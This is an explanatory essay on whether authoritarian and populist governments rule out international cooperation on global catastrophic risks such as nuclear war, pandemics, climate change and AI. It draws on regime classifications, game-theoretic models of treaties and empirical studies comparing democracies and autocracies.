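# Whether non-cooperative governments make cooperation on global catastrophic risks impossible

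## What does it mean to say that some governments make cooperation impossible?

A global catastrophic risk is a threat that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide, such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No government can remove all of these dangers alone, so states have tried to manage them through treaties and international bodies, with mixed results. Many of the governments involved are dictatorships, and some elected leaders distrust international bodies on principle. Some people conclude that cooperation is hopeless while such governments hold power. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "cooperation", "such governments" and "hopeless" mean.

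### Risks that cross borders

There is no agreed threshold for a global catastrophe. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, trace the phrase to a book by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. The book suggested a threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses. Later writers proposed the death of 10% or 25% of the world's population. Covid-19 killed between 7 and 20 million people, so it may have passed the 10 million threshold, but it fell far short of 10% of the population. The influenza of 1918 also fell short of 10%, killing 5.4% of humanity at the highest estimate. Existential risks, which threaten extinction or a collapse without recovery, are the most extreme global catastrophic risks.

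In each of the four examples, one state's safety depends on another's conduct in a different way. A country that stays out of a nuclear war may still go hungry, because soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight, and harvests would fail far from the fighting. If a government hides an outbreak for a few weeks, travellers carry the disease to other countries before they have prepared. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from. AI has caused no catastrophe on this scale, but the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that it will cause an existential one this century at about 1 in 10. Sundaram and Mani note that critics call this figure subjective. A government that skips AI safety work to get ahead exposes other countries to the risks from its systems and gives its rivals a reason to skip the work too.

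The number of governments that have to act depends on the danger. One capable state could deal with some dangers for everybody, while protection against others depends on the sum of all states' efforts or on the least careful state.

### Authoritarian, populist and non-cooperative governments

An authoritarian government, or autocracy, is one in which voters cannot remove their leaders through free and fair elections. V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, publishes a yearly list of the governments that fit this definition. The latest edition, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), sorts governments into four classes. A closed autocracy, such as China or Saudi Arabia, holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy, such as Russia or India, holds multiparty elections, but speech,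 association or the vote itself is not free enough for the country to count as a democracy. In an electoral democracy, all three are free enough. A liberal democracy, such as Germany or Japan, also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive.

A populist government is one whose leader claims to speak for the true people against a corrupt elite. Under the standard definition, which appears in a short University of Oslo guide, the distinction between the pure people and the corrupt elite is moral and doesn't depend on income. Good Authority, a political science site, credits the definition to Cas Mudde and adds that populists refuse to accept that more than one view of the common good can be legitimate, which matters for international bodies. A forceful leader who criticises elites is not necessarily a populist.

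Only some populist governments are autocratic, and some autocracies are not populist. Monash Lens' *What is populism?* lists Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Viktor Orbán among prominent right-wing populists. V-Dem's classification for the end of 2025 puts the United States under Trump among the electoral democracies, after it ceased to be a liberal democracy that year, and classes India under Modi and Hungary under Orbán as electoral autocracies. Saudi Arabia is an autocracy too, but its hereditary monarchy does not need to claim, as populists do, that it speaks for the people.

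Hungary also shows where the definition of autocracy can mislead. Voters ended Orbán's sixteen years in power in April 2026 (Visegrad Insight, *Political Economy of Péter Magyar's Victory*, 2026), only months after the date to which V-Dem's label applies. His defeat does not contradict the label, which depends on whether elections are free and fair, because incumbents sometimes lose unfair elections. *Elections Without Democracy* (Levitsky and Way, 2002) uses the term "competitive authoritarianism" for regimes in which the contest is unfair but the opposition can still win.

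Excluding autocracies from cooperation would exclude most of the world's people. Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with about 6 billion people, or 74% of humanity, living in the autocracies. Only 7% live in liberal democracies. The country count is somewhat uncertain because 21 countries are so close to the boundary between autocracy and democracy that the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105. The list also includes some places that are not sovereign states, such as Hong Kong and Zanzibar.

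The population figure depends heavily on V-Dem's decision to classify India as an autocracy. According to Our World in Data, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people account for most of that fall. If V-Dem still counted India as a democracy, the share of humanity living under autocracy would be nearer 57%.

For catastrophic risk, however, which states count as non-cooperative matters more than how many do. Five of the nine states with nuclear weapons (Russia, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea) are autocracies in V-Dem's table. China is also the largest emitter of greenhouse gases and the main rival of the United States in AI. A rule that also excluded populist democracies would remove the United States, leaving Britain, France and Israel as the only nuclear powers included.

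Neither label describes how a government behaves towards other states. A government is non-cooperative, in the sense that matters for catastrophic risk, if it refuses, leaves, weakens or breaks agreements on a given risk. The same government may be non-cooperative on one risk and dependable on another.

### Joining, keeping and depth

*Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons, 2009) defines a treaty as a formal agreement between sovereign states, usually in writing. Under one such treaty, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, richer countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. It is a convenient example for distinguishing three meanings of "cooperation".

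Participation means joining an agreement and staying in it. Democracies sometimes fail to do this. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and Canada ratified it and then withdrew.

Compliance means keeping an agreement. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) examines the final figures for the 36 countries, including Russia, that took full part in the protocol. Nine emitted more than they had promised, but the protocol allowed them to make up the difference with carbon units from elsewhere. After they did so, all 36 countries were in compliance.

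Depth is how far an agreement changes what states would have done anyway. Russia's target was to stay at its emissions level of 1990. Soviet industry had collapsed in the meantime, so Russia could meet the target by doing nothing and had spare allowances to sell. An autocracy therefore joined a climate treaty and kept it, and its compliance is evidence of almost nothing. (Poland and other new democracies in eastern Europe had much the same windfall.)

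The concept of depth comes from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996). They were answering scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and who concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues compared this to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can still play cleanly if it picks easier pieces. States also choose which treaties to sign, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they avoid the hard ones.

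Deeper treaties can also attract fewer participants. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, a study of more than 200 global environmental treaties, found that fewer states join when obligations are specific. Monitoring and enforcement provisions did not reduce participation, and offers of assistance raised it. *Consensus Treaties* (Barrett, 2002) uses a theoretical model to show that countries will often do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty that everyone joins than with a "narrow but deep" one.

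### Four versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that cooperation on catastrophic risks is impossible while authoritarian or populist governments hold power in the states that matter. Realism, a school of international relations, is pessimistic about cooperation in general. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, an essay by a doctoral student in the field, explains that realists start from the absence of any authority above states, so each state must worry that its partners will cheat or will gain more from a bargain than it does. But those worries apply to two democracies as well. Since the claim is about the kind of government, its defenders need a further reason why autocrats or populists are worse. This version is also the easiest to refute, because one agreement that such a government kept, and that lowered a catastrophic risk, would be enough. Russia's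 record under Kyoto technically contradicts the claim but does little to undermine the idea behind it.

A more careful critic would say that only shallow cooperation is possible, since such governments sign what costs them nothing. Downs and colleagues offer a model of why depth is hard to sustain. Two states have tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them by the same proportion. Either can cheat for one period and pocket a gain, after which the other restores its high tariff for a number of periods as punishment. The treaty holds if

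gain from cheating ≤ loss per period of punishment × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ),

where n is the number of periods of punishment and δ, the discount factor, is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. The temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty as the cuts get deeper, so deeper treaties need longer punishments. With δ at 0.95, two periods are enough to protect a cut of 5%. The sum in brackets can never exceed 19, however long the punishment lasts, and no cut deeper than about 37% survives.

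The model doesn't include how either state chooses its rulers. Regime type could still matter by affecting δ. For a ruler who expects to fall soon and discounts the future at 0.8, the sum can never exceed 4, so the deepest sustainable treaty is shallower. But an autocrat who expects to rule for decades may be more patient than a president facing an election, so it isn't obvious whether autocracy makes deep treaties harder or easier to sustain. An agreement would refute the shallow-only version if it made an authoritarian or populist government give up something it would otherwise have kept, and the government went on doing without it. This is hard to establish because nobody observes what would have happened without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at the time of signing, or the trend before it, as a baseline, and admit that both are crude.

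The third version is that cooperation is possible on only some risks. States may be able to count missiles but not inspect laboratories, or leaders may fear nuclear war, which would kill them, more than warming, which will mostly harm their successors. This version is wrong if such governments have kept deep agreements on all four risks or on none of them. It is also wrong if democracies do no better on the risks where autocracies fail, because the obstacle is then the nature of the risk and not the governments.

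The last and weakest claim is that cooperation with these governments is possible but slower and less reliable. Because this claim is about averages, no single case can refute it, and testing it requires comparing many states and treaties. It would be false if autocracies and populist governments joined equally demanding treaties as readily as other states, ratified them as quickly, and broke or left them no more often. The comparison has to be with what democracies actually do, which can include staying out of a treaty, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol, or leaving one, as Canada did.

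### Two strategies

The domestic-politics-first strategy puts reforming or replacing non-cooperative governments ahead of reaching agreements with them. Its supporters reason that conduct abroad follows from politics at home, so a ruler who answers to no voters, or who wins votes by attacking international bodies, will sign few agreements and keep even fewer. They therefore favor promoting fair elections, independent courts and a free press, and addressing the grievances that populists exploit. Andrew Leigh's *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* (2021), which links populism to catastrophic risk, belongs to this line of thought. Hungary offers an example of the change supporters hope for, though not on a catastrophic risk. Infobae's *El triunfo electoral de Péter Magyar abre una nueva etapa política* (2026) reports that Magyar, who defeated Orbán, promised to return the country to the International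 Criminal Court after Orbán had taken it out. The strategy assumes that political change can come soon enough to matter for the risk in question, and that the new government will behave differently on that risk.

The common-ground strategy seeks limited agreements now, based on interests that governments already share, whatever their domestic politics. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* summarizes the approach as "work with states as they are, not what we wish them to be". It advises proposals that reduce a state's military and economic strength as little as possible, since demands for large sacrifices, such as abolishing nuclear weapons, would meet great political resistance. It also recommends working through scientists, companies and laboratories, which have more freedom than officials who must defend the national interest. Supporters draw on the theory that repeated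 dealings make cooperation rational even between self-interested states, because a state that cheats can suffer for it in later dealings. Negotiators can increase the penalty for cheating by linking issues, so that a state that breaks an arms agreement also faces higher tariffs. The strategy assumes that interests overlap enough for an agreement to reduce the danger, and that partners can detect cheating in time to respond.

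## Which risks need every government, and which do not?

Economists would call protection from a global catastrophe a public good. One country's safety does not reduce another's, and nobody can withhold the benefit from a country that did nothing to help. Each government therefore has a reason to free-ride, leaving the work to others. A state can stop its citizens from free-riding on an army by taxing them to pay for it, but no authority can tax states. The damage one unwilling government does depends on how countries' efforts combine.

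In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer added two cases to the usual assumption that contributions to a public good simply add up. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides, and under a best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets the level for everyone. Scott Barrett, whose model of broad but shallow treaties appeared earlier, applied these ideas to countries in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). He also included mutual restraint, where countries supply the good by not doing something.

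### What one holdout changes

Asteroid deflection is the standard best-shot problem. If one country can push the asteroid off course, everyone is safe. According to Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), this can happen without any agreement if the benefit to the country that gains most is greater than the total cost. That country then has a reason to pay for the whole deflection, even if other governments refuse to contribute. If no country gains enough on its own, several have to share the cost, and a refusal matters only if the rest can't make up the shortfall.

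Best-shot problems can go unsolved because each capable country may wait for another to act. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that free-riding would be greatest under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule, and their experiments supported this prediction.

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions requires cooperation from the large emitters, but not from every government. It is a total-effort problem, so if one government refuses, the world loses roughly that government's share of the cuts. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to have a significant impact. A refusal by China or the United States would matter much more. The loss can also exceed the refusing country's share, because emission cuts raise costs for industry in the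 countries that make them, and some production then moves to countries that don't. Even so, half the intended cuts would be much better than none.

Disease eradication is the clearest weakest-link problem. While a disease survives in one country it can return to the others, so they all have to keep vaccinating. A single holdout therefore denies every country the benefit of eradication, though each can still benefit from controlling the disease at home. But a country often has little to gain by holding out, because once every other country has eliminated the disease, it can complete the eradication and stop paying for vaccination too. Barrett's Task Force chapter concludes that coordination should have been enough to eradicate smallpox, except that some poor countries lacked the means. In such cases the weak link is a government that cannot act, and money or vaccinators will help more than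 diplomatic pressure.

Limiting nuclear tests depends on mutual restraint. One more test may do little direct harm to the rest of the world, but the testing state learns something about its weapons, and its rivals may then want to test as well. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes a moratorium between the United States and the Soviet Union that held for nearly three years, across two American presidencies. It had only two parties, so it collapsed when Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. In a larger group, the effect of a defection depends on whether the other members feel threatened by the state that defects. An arms agreement between great powers might survive a small country's refusal to join, but probably not a rival's.

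### Twenty states and one weak link

Weakest-link problems are demanding even when every government is fairly reliable. Suppose that containing a dangerous pathogen requires 20 states to follow safety rules. Each complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all of them comply is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If each of the 20 states complies with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them comply rises to 0.82. But if 0.99 is the probability for a single year, the chance that all of them comply for ten years running is about 0.13.

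This calculation does not include how the 20 states choose their rulers. Twenty democracies that each have a 0.95 probability of complying would do much worse than twenty dictatorships at 0.99. Regime type matters if it changes the probability that a state complies, which is an empirical question.

The calculation also shows that effort does most good when directed at the least reliable state. If 19 states each have a 0.99 probability of complying and one has a 0.5 probability, the chance of full compliance is 0.41. Making the 19 reliable states perfect would raise it only to 0.5, while bringing the unreliable one up to 0.99 would double it to 0.82. If the unreliable state is an autocracy, refusing to deal with it until it becomes a democracy means giving up the largest available improvement in the meantime.

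Two of the assumptions make the picture too bleak. A breach of the rules does not always release a pathogen, so 0.36 is the chance of perfect compliance and not the chance of escaping disaster. States are also not independent of one another. If all 20 answered to the same effective inspectors, they would tend to comply together or fail together, and in the extreme case where they always behaved alike the chance of full compliance would be 0.95. (Common causes can also work in the other direction, for instance if a technical advance makes the rules harder to enforce everywhere at once.)

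### Are engineered pandemics and AI weakest-link problems?

Most large dangers combine several kinds of problem. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) reproduces Barrett's classification, which lists not using nuclear weapons under mutual restraint and securing nuclear materials under weakest-link problems, where a single reckless government could defeat everyone else's efforts. People who worry about engineered pandemics and advanced AI sometimes treat both as weakest-link problems. If they are right, the numbers above apply.

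The release of an engineered pathogen is a weakest-link risk, because a careful laboratory in one country does not make up for a careless one in another. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in this category in his Task Force chapter, since a pathogen released anywhere would leave every other country vulnerable. Even a government that complies may fail to stop a private group on its territory, so the probability of preventing a release depends partly on governments' competence.

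The response to a release depends less on the weakest country. One country can develop a vaccine that the rest can use, and Barrett lists the suppression of an outbreak at its source as a best-shot good. He also expects countries that cannot rely on one another to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. That is too little prevention for the world as a whole, but it means that one government's failure need not be fatal to everyone else. How far this is true depends on the pathogen, because a vaccine that takes six months is of limited use against a disease that spreads in six weeks.

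For AI, the weakest-link argument is that one uncontrolled system might become powerful enough to overwhelm everybody, however careful other developers had been. This could happen only if the system pulled so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and if the reckless party could build it in the first place. A government without the necessary chips or engineers therefore cannot be the weak link.

Grace divides the problem differently. Working out how to control a superintelligent system is a best-shot problem, because one country's solution could serve all. Preventing any country, or a faction within it, from using such a system to capture the benefits for itself requires mutual restraint. If countries expect rivals to try, they may race to build the system first and neglect safety. Grace was considering a future in which governments lead the development of AI. Companies lead it today, so governments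 would have to restrain their companies as well as themselves.

Grace's division seems closer to the truth, with one qualification. A safety method protects nobody if a developer in a hurry does not use it, so there is still a weakest-link problem among the developers able to build the most dangerous systems. For now there are few of them, so an agreement would need the few states where they work, but not most of the world's governments. If building such systems becomes much cheaper, the group will grow and the odds will start to resemble those for the 20 states.

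### Patience and detection

Researchers usually model mutual restraint between two rival states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state chooses whether to hold back or cheat. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, cheating gives each state a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1, although both would prefer 3. Barrett (1999) calls the single-round game fatal to the collective good when there is no authority above the players.

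Real rivals meet repeatedly, and each can threaten to answer any cheating by never holding back again. Let δ again be the discount factor, the weight on the next period. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A state can therefore keep the agreement purely out of self-interest if it cares at least half as much about next year as about this year.

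This assumes that the partner notices the cheating at once. Suppose instead that a cheat collects 5 for k periods before anyone finds out, and gets 1 from then on. The condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

If cheating stays hidden for five periods, δ must be at least 0.87, and if it stays hidden for ten, at least 0.93. Poor inspection can therefore make an agreement fail between patient states, even if the same agreement would hold between fairly impatient states under good inspection.

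The same condition gives the longest delay in detecting cheating that an agreement can survive. The partner must discover cheating within three periods if δ is 0.8, and within thirteen if δ is 0.95. Faster detection can therefore make up for a partner's impatience. This is useful because outsiders can build satellites and negotiate inspections more easily than they can make a ruler more patient.

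In this model, regime type can matter only by changing the payoffs, the discount factor or the time it takes to discover cheating. *Violating International Law Is Contagious* (Dothan 2022) argues that it changes the discount factor. On this account, autocrats give little weight to their country's later reputation because they care mostly about staying in power and may face severe personal consequences if they lose it, while democratic leaders care about their country's future prosperity and may want to bind their successors. The argument is plausible for a dictator who fears a coup next month, but less so for one who expects to rule for decades. Secretive governments may also hide violations for longer, which would raise k. So there are reasons to expect some difference between regimes, but a particular leader's prospects and a treaty's inspections could easily outweigh it.

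The two-player formula also greatly overstates the prospects for cooperation in large groups. In Barrett's example of pollution in the Great Lakes, the United States and Canada can each credibly threaten to stop cleaning up if the other does. With many countries, resuming pollution to punish one of them mostly hurts the countries doing the punishing, so the threat is less credible. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, other countries went ahead with their cuts anyway. This was public-spirited, but it meant the United States faced little penalty for staying out. The problem would remain even if every country were a democracy.

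### When fear is enough

Passing the test for δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each state expects the other to cheat in every round, the best reply is to cheat too, however patient they both are. Game theorists study this problem of trust with the stag hunt, which Dothan uses as a model of international law.

Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Unlike a player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, neither hunter gains by deserting a partner who stays, because half a stag is better than a hare. But a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing, so doubt about the partner is enough to make desertion sensible.

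Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 2 and catching nothing is worth 0. With two hunters, each should stay if the other is at least 50% likely to stay. Now suppose the stag requires 20 hunters, and each share is still worth 4. A hunter should stay only if there is at least a 50% chance that all 19 others will, which requires being about 96% sure of each one. If they are only 95% sure of one another, they should all hunt hares instead, even though they all prefer the stag and nobody wants to cheat.

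A weakest-link problem can have this structure. The chance that twenty states, each 95% reliable, all comply may therefore be lower than the 0.36 calculated earlier, because states that know how reliable the others are may never begin. Inspections and early, visible compliance help by giving states grounds for confidence, even when no government intended to cheat.

Dothan thinks that autocracies can set off a collapse of cooperation. An autocracy breaks its obligations even towards partners that keep theirs. Democracies that deal with it stop complying to avoid being exploited, which gives other democracies reason to distrust them. Dothan sees little hope of stopping the spread, since states cannot move away from bad neighbours and have no effective system for punishing them.

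If this is right, a few non-cooperative governments could ruin cooperation for the rest. But the argument depends on autocrats being impatient and on democracies responding to one state's violation by treating other states worse. Democracies don't need to do that under a bilateral treaty, since a government can stop honouring an arms agreement with one rival and still keep its agreements with its allies. Non-cooperation is more likely to spread when everyone's safety depends on a shared effort, such as containing pathogens.

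### Disaster without an enemy

Laboratory experiments can test whether cooperation fails only when someone sets out to obstruct it. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten members. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, a "catastrophe" cost each member money, €15 in the basic version. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

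When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, the obvious solution was for each of the ten students to contribute 15. Each student then went home with €32.50, including a fixed endowment that could not be spent on chips. If nobody contributed, each got €16. A student who gave nothing while the other nine gave 15 each would have ended with €22.75. The game was therefore a stag hunt, in which a player does best by contributing if the others contribute enough for the group to succeed.

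Eight of the ten groups reached the threshold. In each of the two that failed, one player contributed far less than pledged. All ten groups succeeded in another version, in which the students knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. A computerised wheel set it between 100 and 200 after the students had contributed. Groups gave about 77 chips on average, and nine of the ten were certain to suffer the catastrophe. The tenth reduced its risk to 93% but still suffered it. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, seven groups were certain to fail and the other three faced risks of at least 80%.

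Uncertainty about the threshold had turned the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma by changing the students' incentives, not by making them more hostile or less intelligent. Once a group had passed 100 chips, another expensive chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The chip cost €1 and was worth €0.20 to its buyer (€0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05), but it was worth €2 to the group as a whole.

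The theory also predicts that an expensive chip is worth buying for selfish reasons only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150.

| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
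|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to succeed still had at least a 30% chance. When the range widened to 140 to 160, every group failed. This small increase in scientific uncertainty ruined cooperation and also made the players look dishonest. A reader who saw only the last column might think the students in the bottom row were unreliable, but all the students came from the same population.

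The players in these experiments were equally wealthy students playing for about €30, and they contributed only once, so they could not retaliate or build a reputation over time. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often real negotiations between governments fail. But they do show that players with identical interests and no ideology can still break pledges and end in collective disaster, so it is risky to infer from a failed climate negotiation that some governments set out to wreck it.

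Public criticism did not help much either. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports on a later version of the game with a "name-and-shame" review. Players pledged more but mostly contributed less than they had promised, and barely more than without the review. However, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups with no threshold.

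Barrett and Dannenberg suggest using treaties to change governments' incentives where fear of catastrophe is not enough. Their model is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay out. Once enough countries have joined, staying out costs more than joining, so even a government that doesn't care about the ozone layer has a reason to join. Anomaly, writing in 2009, objects that Montreal also had an easier task than Kyoto, because substitutes for the chemicals it banned were cheap and alternatives to fossil fuels were not. Trade restrictions are harder to agree on when the cuts they enforce are expensive, whatever kind of government has to make them.

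## Do authoritarian governments join and keep agreements less than democracies?

The calculation for 20 states left open whether autocracies comply less often than democracies. Political scientists have compared the two since at least the 1980s and have usually concluded that democracies cooperate more. But most of the evidence is about joining organizations and signing treaties. There is much less on whether governments then keep their promises, which the calculation depends on.

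### Voters, courts and generals

*Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) collects the usual reasons for expecting democracies to be more likely to join and keep agreements. Elected leaders need broad support, so they gain from agreements that benefit most people, while an autocrat can stay in power by satisfying a small group. Courts and legislatures make it harder for elected leaders to break their promises, so other states are more willing to make agreements with them. Autocrats also tend to guard their sovereignty more closely, partly because foreign sanctions could leave them with less to give their supporters.

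Openness may be another advantage of democracies. *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (Bättig and Bernauer, 2009) argues that free research and travel make the public more aware of dangers that are hard to see, such as climate change. Openness should also help with verification, since journalists and opposition politicians may expose a violation that foreign inspectors would miss.

One reply is that autocrats also answer to somebody. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the harm a leader suffers at home for going back on a public commitment. In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Jessica Weeks argued that many autocrats face such costs, because generals or senior party members can punish a leader who backs down. They can do so only if they can act together. A ruler who appoints every general, and whose secret police can arrest plotters one at a time, has much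 less to fear. Weeks was writing about threats in international crises, and the argument may apply only partly to treaties. Party elders who would remove a leader over a humiliating retreat may not care whether he reports an outbreak on time.

Hyde and Saunders (2020), in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, accept that domestic audiences sometimes constrain an autocrat as tightly as an elected leader. But they argue that constraints are generally tighter by default in democracies, and that autocrats can't tighten their own as easily or safely as elected leaders can.

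Another reply is that elections can undo cooperation. Voters who dislike an agreement can elect a leader who will leave it, as happened when the United States left the Paris climate agreement. Gartzke and Gleditsch made a similar case about military pacts in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). A legislature that could stop a leader from breaking a treaty can also refuse to ratify it.

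Autocrats have their own reasons to cooperate. Fairley and colleagues review a growing body of research on "dictators' clubs", regional organizations through which autocrats give one another money, military help and legitimacy. One study they cite found that autocracies dominate more regional organizations than democracies do. These clubs show that autocrats will join international organizations, but they are weak evidence that autocrats would cooperate on catastrophic risks, because an organization that helps its members stay in power may do nothing about pandemics.

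### Two centuries of membership

Fairley and colleagues tested these arguments on the longest record so far. Their conference paper covers all formal international organizations from 1816 to 2023 and counts how many each state belonged to as a full member each year. In 2023, states belonged to 68 on average. They measure democracy with a V-Dem index that runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how free and fair elections are, who can vote, and how free people are to speak and organize.

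Democracies belonged to more international organizations than autocracies throughout the two centuries. But a raw comparison exaggerates the effect of democracy, because democracies are richer on average and because democracy and international organizations both spread after 1945. Without adjustment, a rise of 0.1 on the democracy index goes with 6.2 more memberships. Adjusting for the size of the economy, income per head, military disputes and major-power status lowers this to 3.4. Also comparing each country only with itself at other times lowers it to 2.7, and removing the trends that all countries in a region shared lowers it to about 1.

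One extra membership is a small gain. A country that rose from 0.2 to 0.8, from a fairly harsh autocracy to a solid democracy, would gain about six.

The authors then looked for the link in every 11-year window, moving forward a year at a time from 1816–1826 to 2013–2023. If democracy always made states more cooperative, the link should appear in most windows. It was strong only just after the Second World War and from the mid-1970s to the early 1990s. Before the war, one window had a statistically significant positive link, and in the 1870s the link was negative for several windows in a row. Since 2000 it has generally been absent.

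Many countries became democracies after 1945 and again in the 1970s and 1980s. The first group founded new organizations, while the second mainly joined existing ones. Mansfield and Pevehouse (2006) argue in *Democratization and International Organizations* that new democracies join because their leaders struggle to convince people that they won't reverse the reforms, and membership can make that promise more credible. Long-established democracies don't have this problem, which may be why the link between democracy and membership faded as the wave of new democracies passed. Autocracies also caught up by joining organizations that democracies had built and by creating their own.

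An alternative explanation is that established democracies had run out of organizations to join. Fairley and colleagues adjusted for the share of available organizations each state already belonged to, and the results for the two strong periods held.

The window method probably understates the link. Few countries change their political system much in 11 years, so a real but modest effect could easily go undetected. Leaving out both strong periods and pooling the rest lowered the overall estimate by more than a third, but a good part of it remained, so democracy may have had a small effect on joining in the other periods too. The paper calls regime type a critical determinant of cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with an effect of one membership that went undetected for long periods.

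Their result on leaving matters more for the claim that autocracies are unreliable partners. In general, changes in how democratic a state was had no clear connection with how many organizations it left. Departures are rare, so a pattern would be hard to spot, but an earlier study of withdrawals also found no correlation.

All this concerns membership, which doesn't show whether a government keeps its commitments. A government can belong to the World Health Organization and still hide an outbreak. A simple count of memberships also gives the World Health Organization the same weight as a small regional organization.

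### Trade agreements as an alarm

The case that democracies cooperate more is stronger in trade. Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff (2002) argue in *Why Democracies Cooperate More* that trade agreements help elected leaders stay in office. Voters can see that prices have gone up, but they can't tell whether the cause is the world economy or tariffs their leader raised to reward favoured industries, so they may vote out a leader who did nothing wrong. The other members of a trade agreement will complain publicly if the leader breaks it, so voters who hear no complaint have a reason to keep him. This protection matters more the more an election decides who governs, and an autocrat who will stay in office whatever the voters think has little use for it.

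A test of the model used 223,568 observations of pairs of countries from 1951 to 1992. It estimated how likely a pair was to enter a preferential trade agreement, which lowers trade barriers among its members, in a given year. The predicted probability was 0.57% for two highly democratic states, 0.28% for a democracy and an autocracy, and 0.13% for two highly autocratic states. If every pair in the sample had been democratic, about 30 would have entered an agreement in an average year, compared with about 7 if every pair had been autocratic. The pattern held with a different measure of democracy and after adjusting for communist planned economies, which rarely joined such agreements.

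The model also conflicts with Dothan's view that autocrats are more impatient than democratic leaders. In the model, a democratic leader discounts the future more heavily than an autocrat because an election may end his career, but he still has more reason to cooperate.

It is unclear how far this applies to catastrophic risks. The mechanism works only if voters want what the agreement requires, and the authors say their model doesn't cover voters who are more protectionist than their leaders. On climate change, voters facing higher fuel prices may similarly want less action than their leaders do. Most voters would not notice a violation of an agreement on laboratory safety or AI in their own lives, though an alarm from abroad might tell them something they could not otherwise learn. The study also counts the agreements that states entered, so it can't show whether democracies kept them better.

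### Environmental promises and results

In *Do Democracies Exhibit Stronger International Environmental Commitment?*, Neumayer (2002) found strong evidence that democracies sign and ratify more environmental treaties and join more environmental organizations. They also protect a larger share of their land and report more reliably under the convention on trade in endangered species. These results held for four measures of democracy, with or without developed countries in the sample. Neumayer contrasts this evidence of commitment with the "somewhat weak" evidence that democracy improves the environment itself. Reporting is his closest measure of treaty compliance, but it is one of the easier treaty obligations to meet.

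Bättig and Bernauer made the same comparison for climate change across 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. They scored each country's political commitment from 0 to 1 and separately examined the level and trend of its emissions. More democratic countries made stronger commitments. Democracy's effect on emissions was ambiguous, and democracies had particular trouble cutting emissions from transport, where cuts are most likely to restrict people's freedom to travel.

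Some of their country figures show how loosely commitment and results were connected:

| Country | Commitment score | Average yearly change in emissions per person, 1990–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.95 | −0.6% |
| Germany | 0.85 | −1.3% |
| Norway | 0.83 | +1.8% |
| China | 0.65 | +4.4% |
| Japan | 0.65 | +0.8% |
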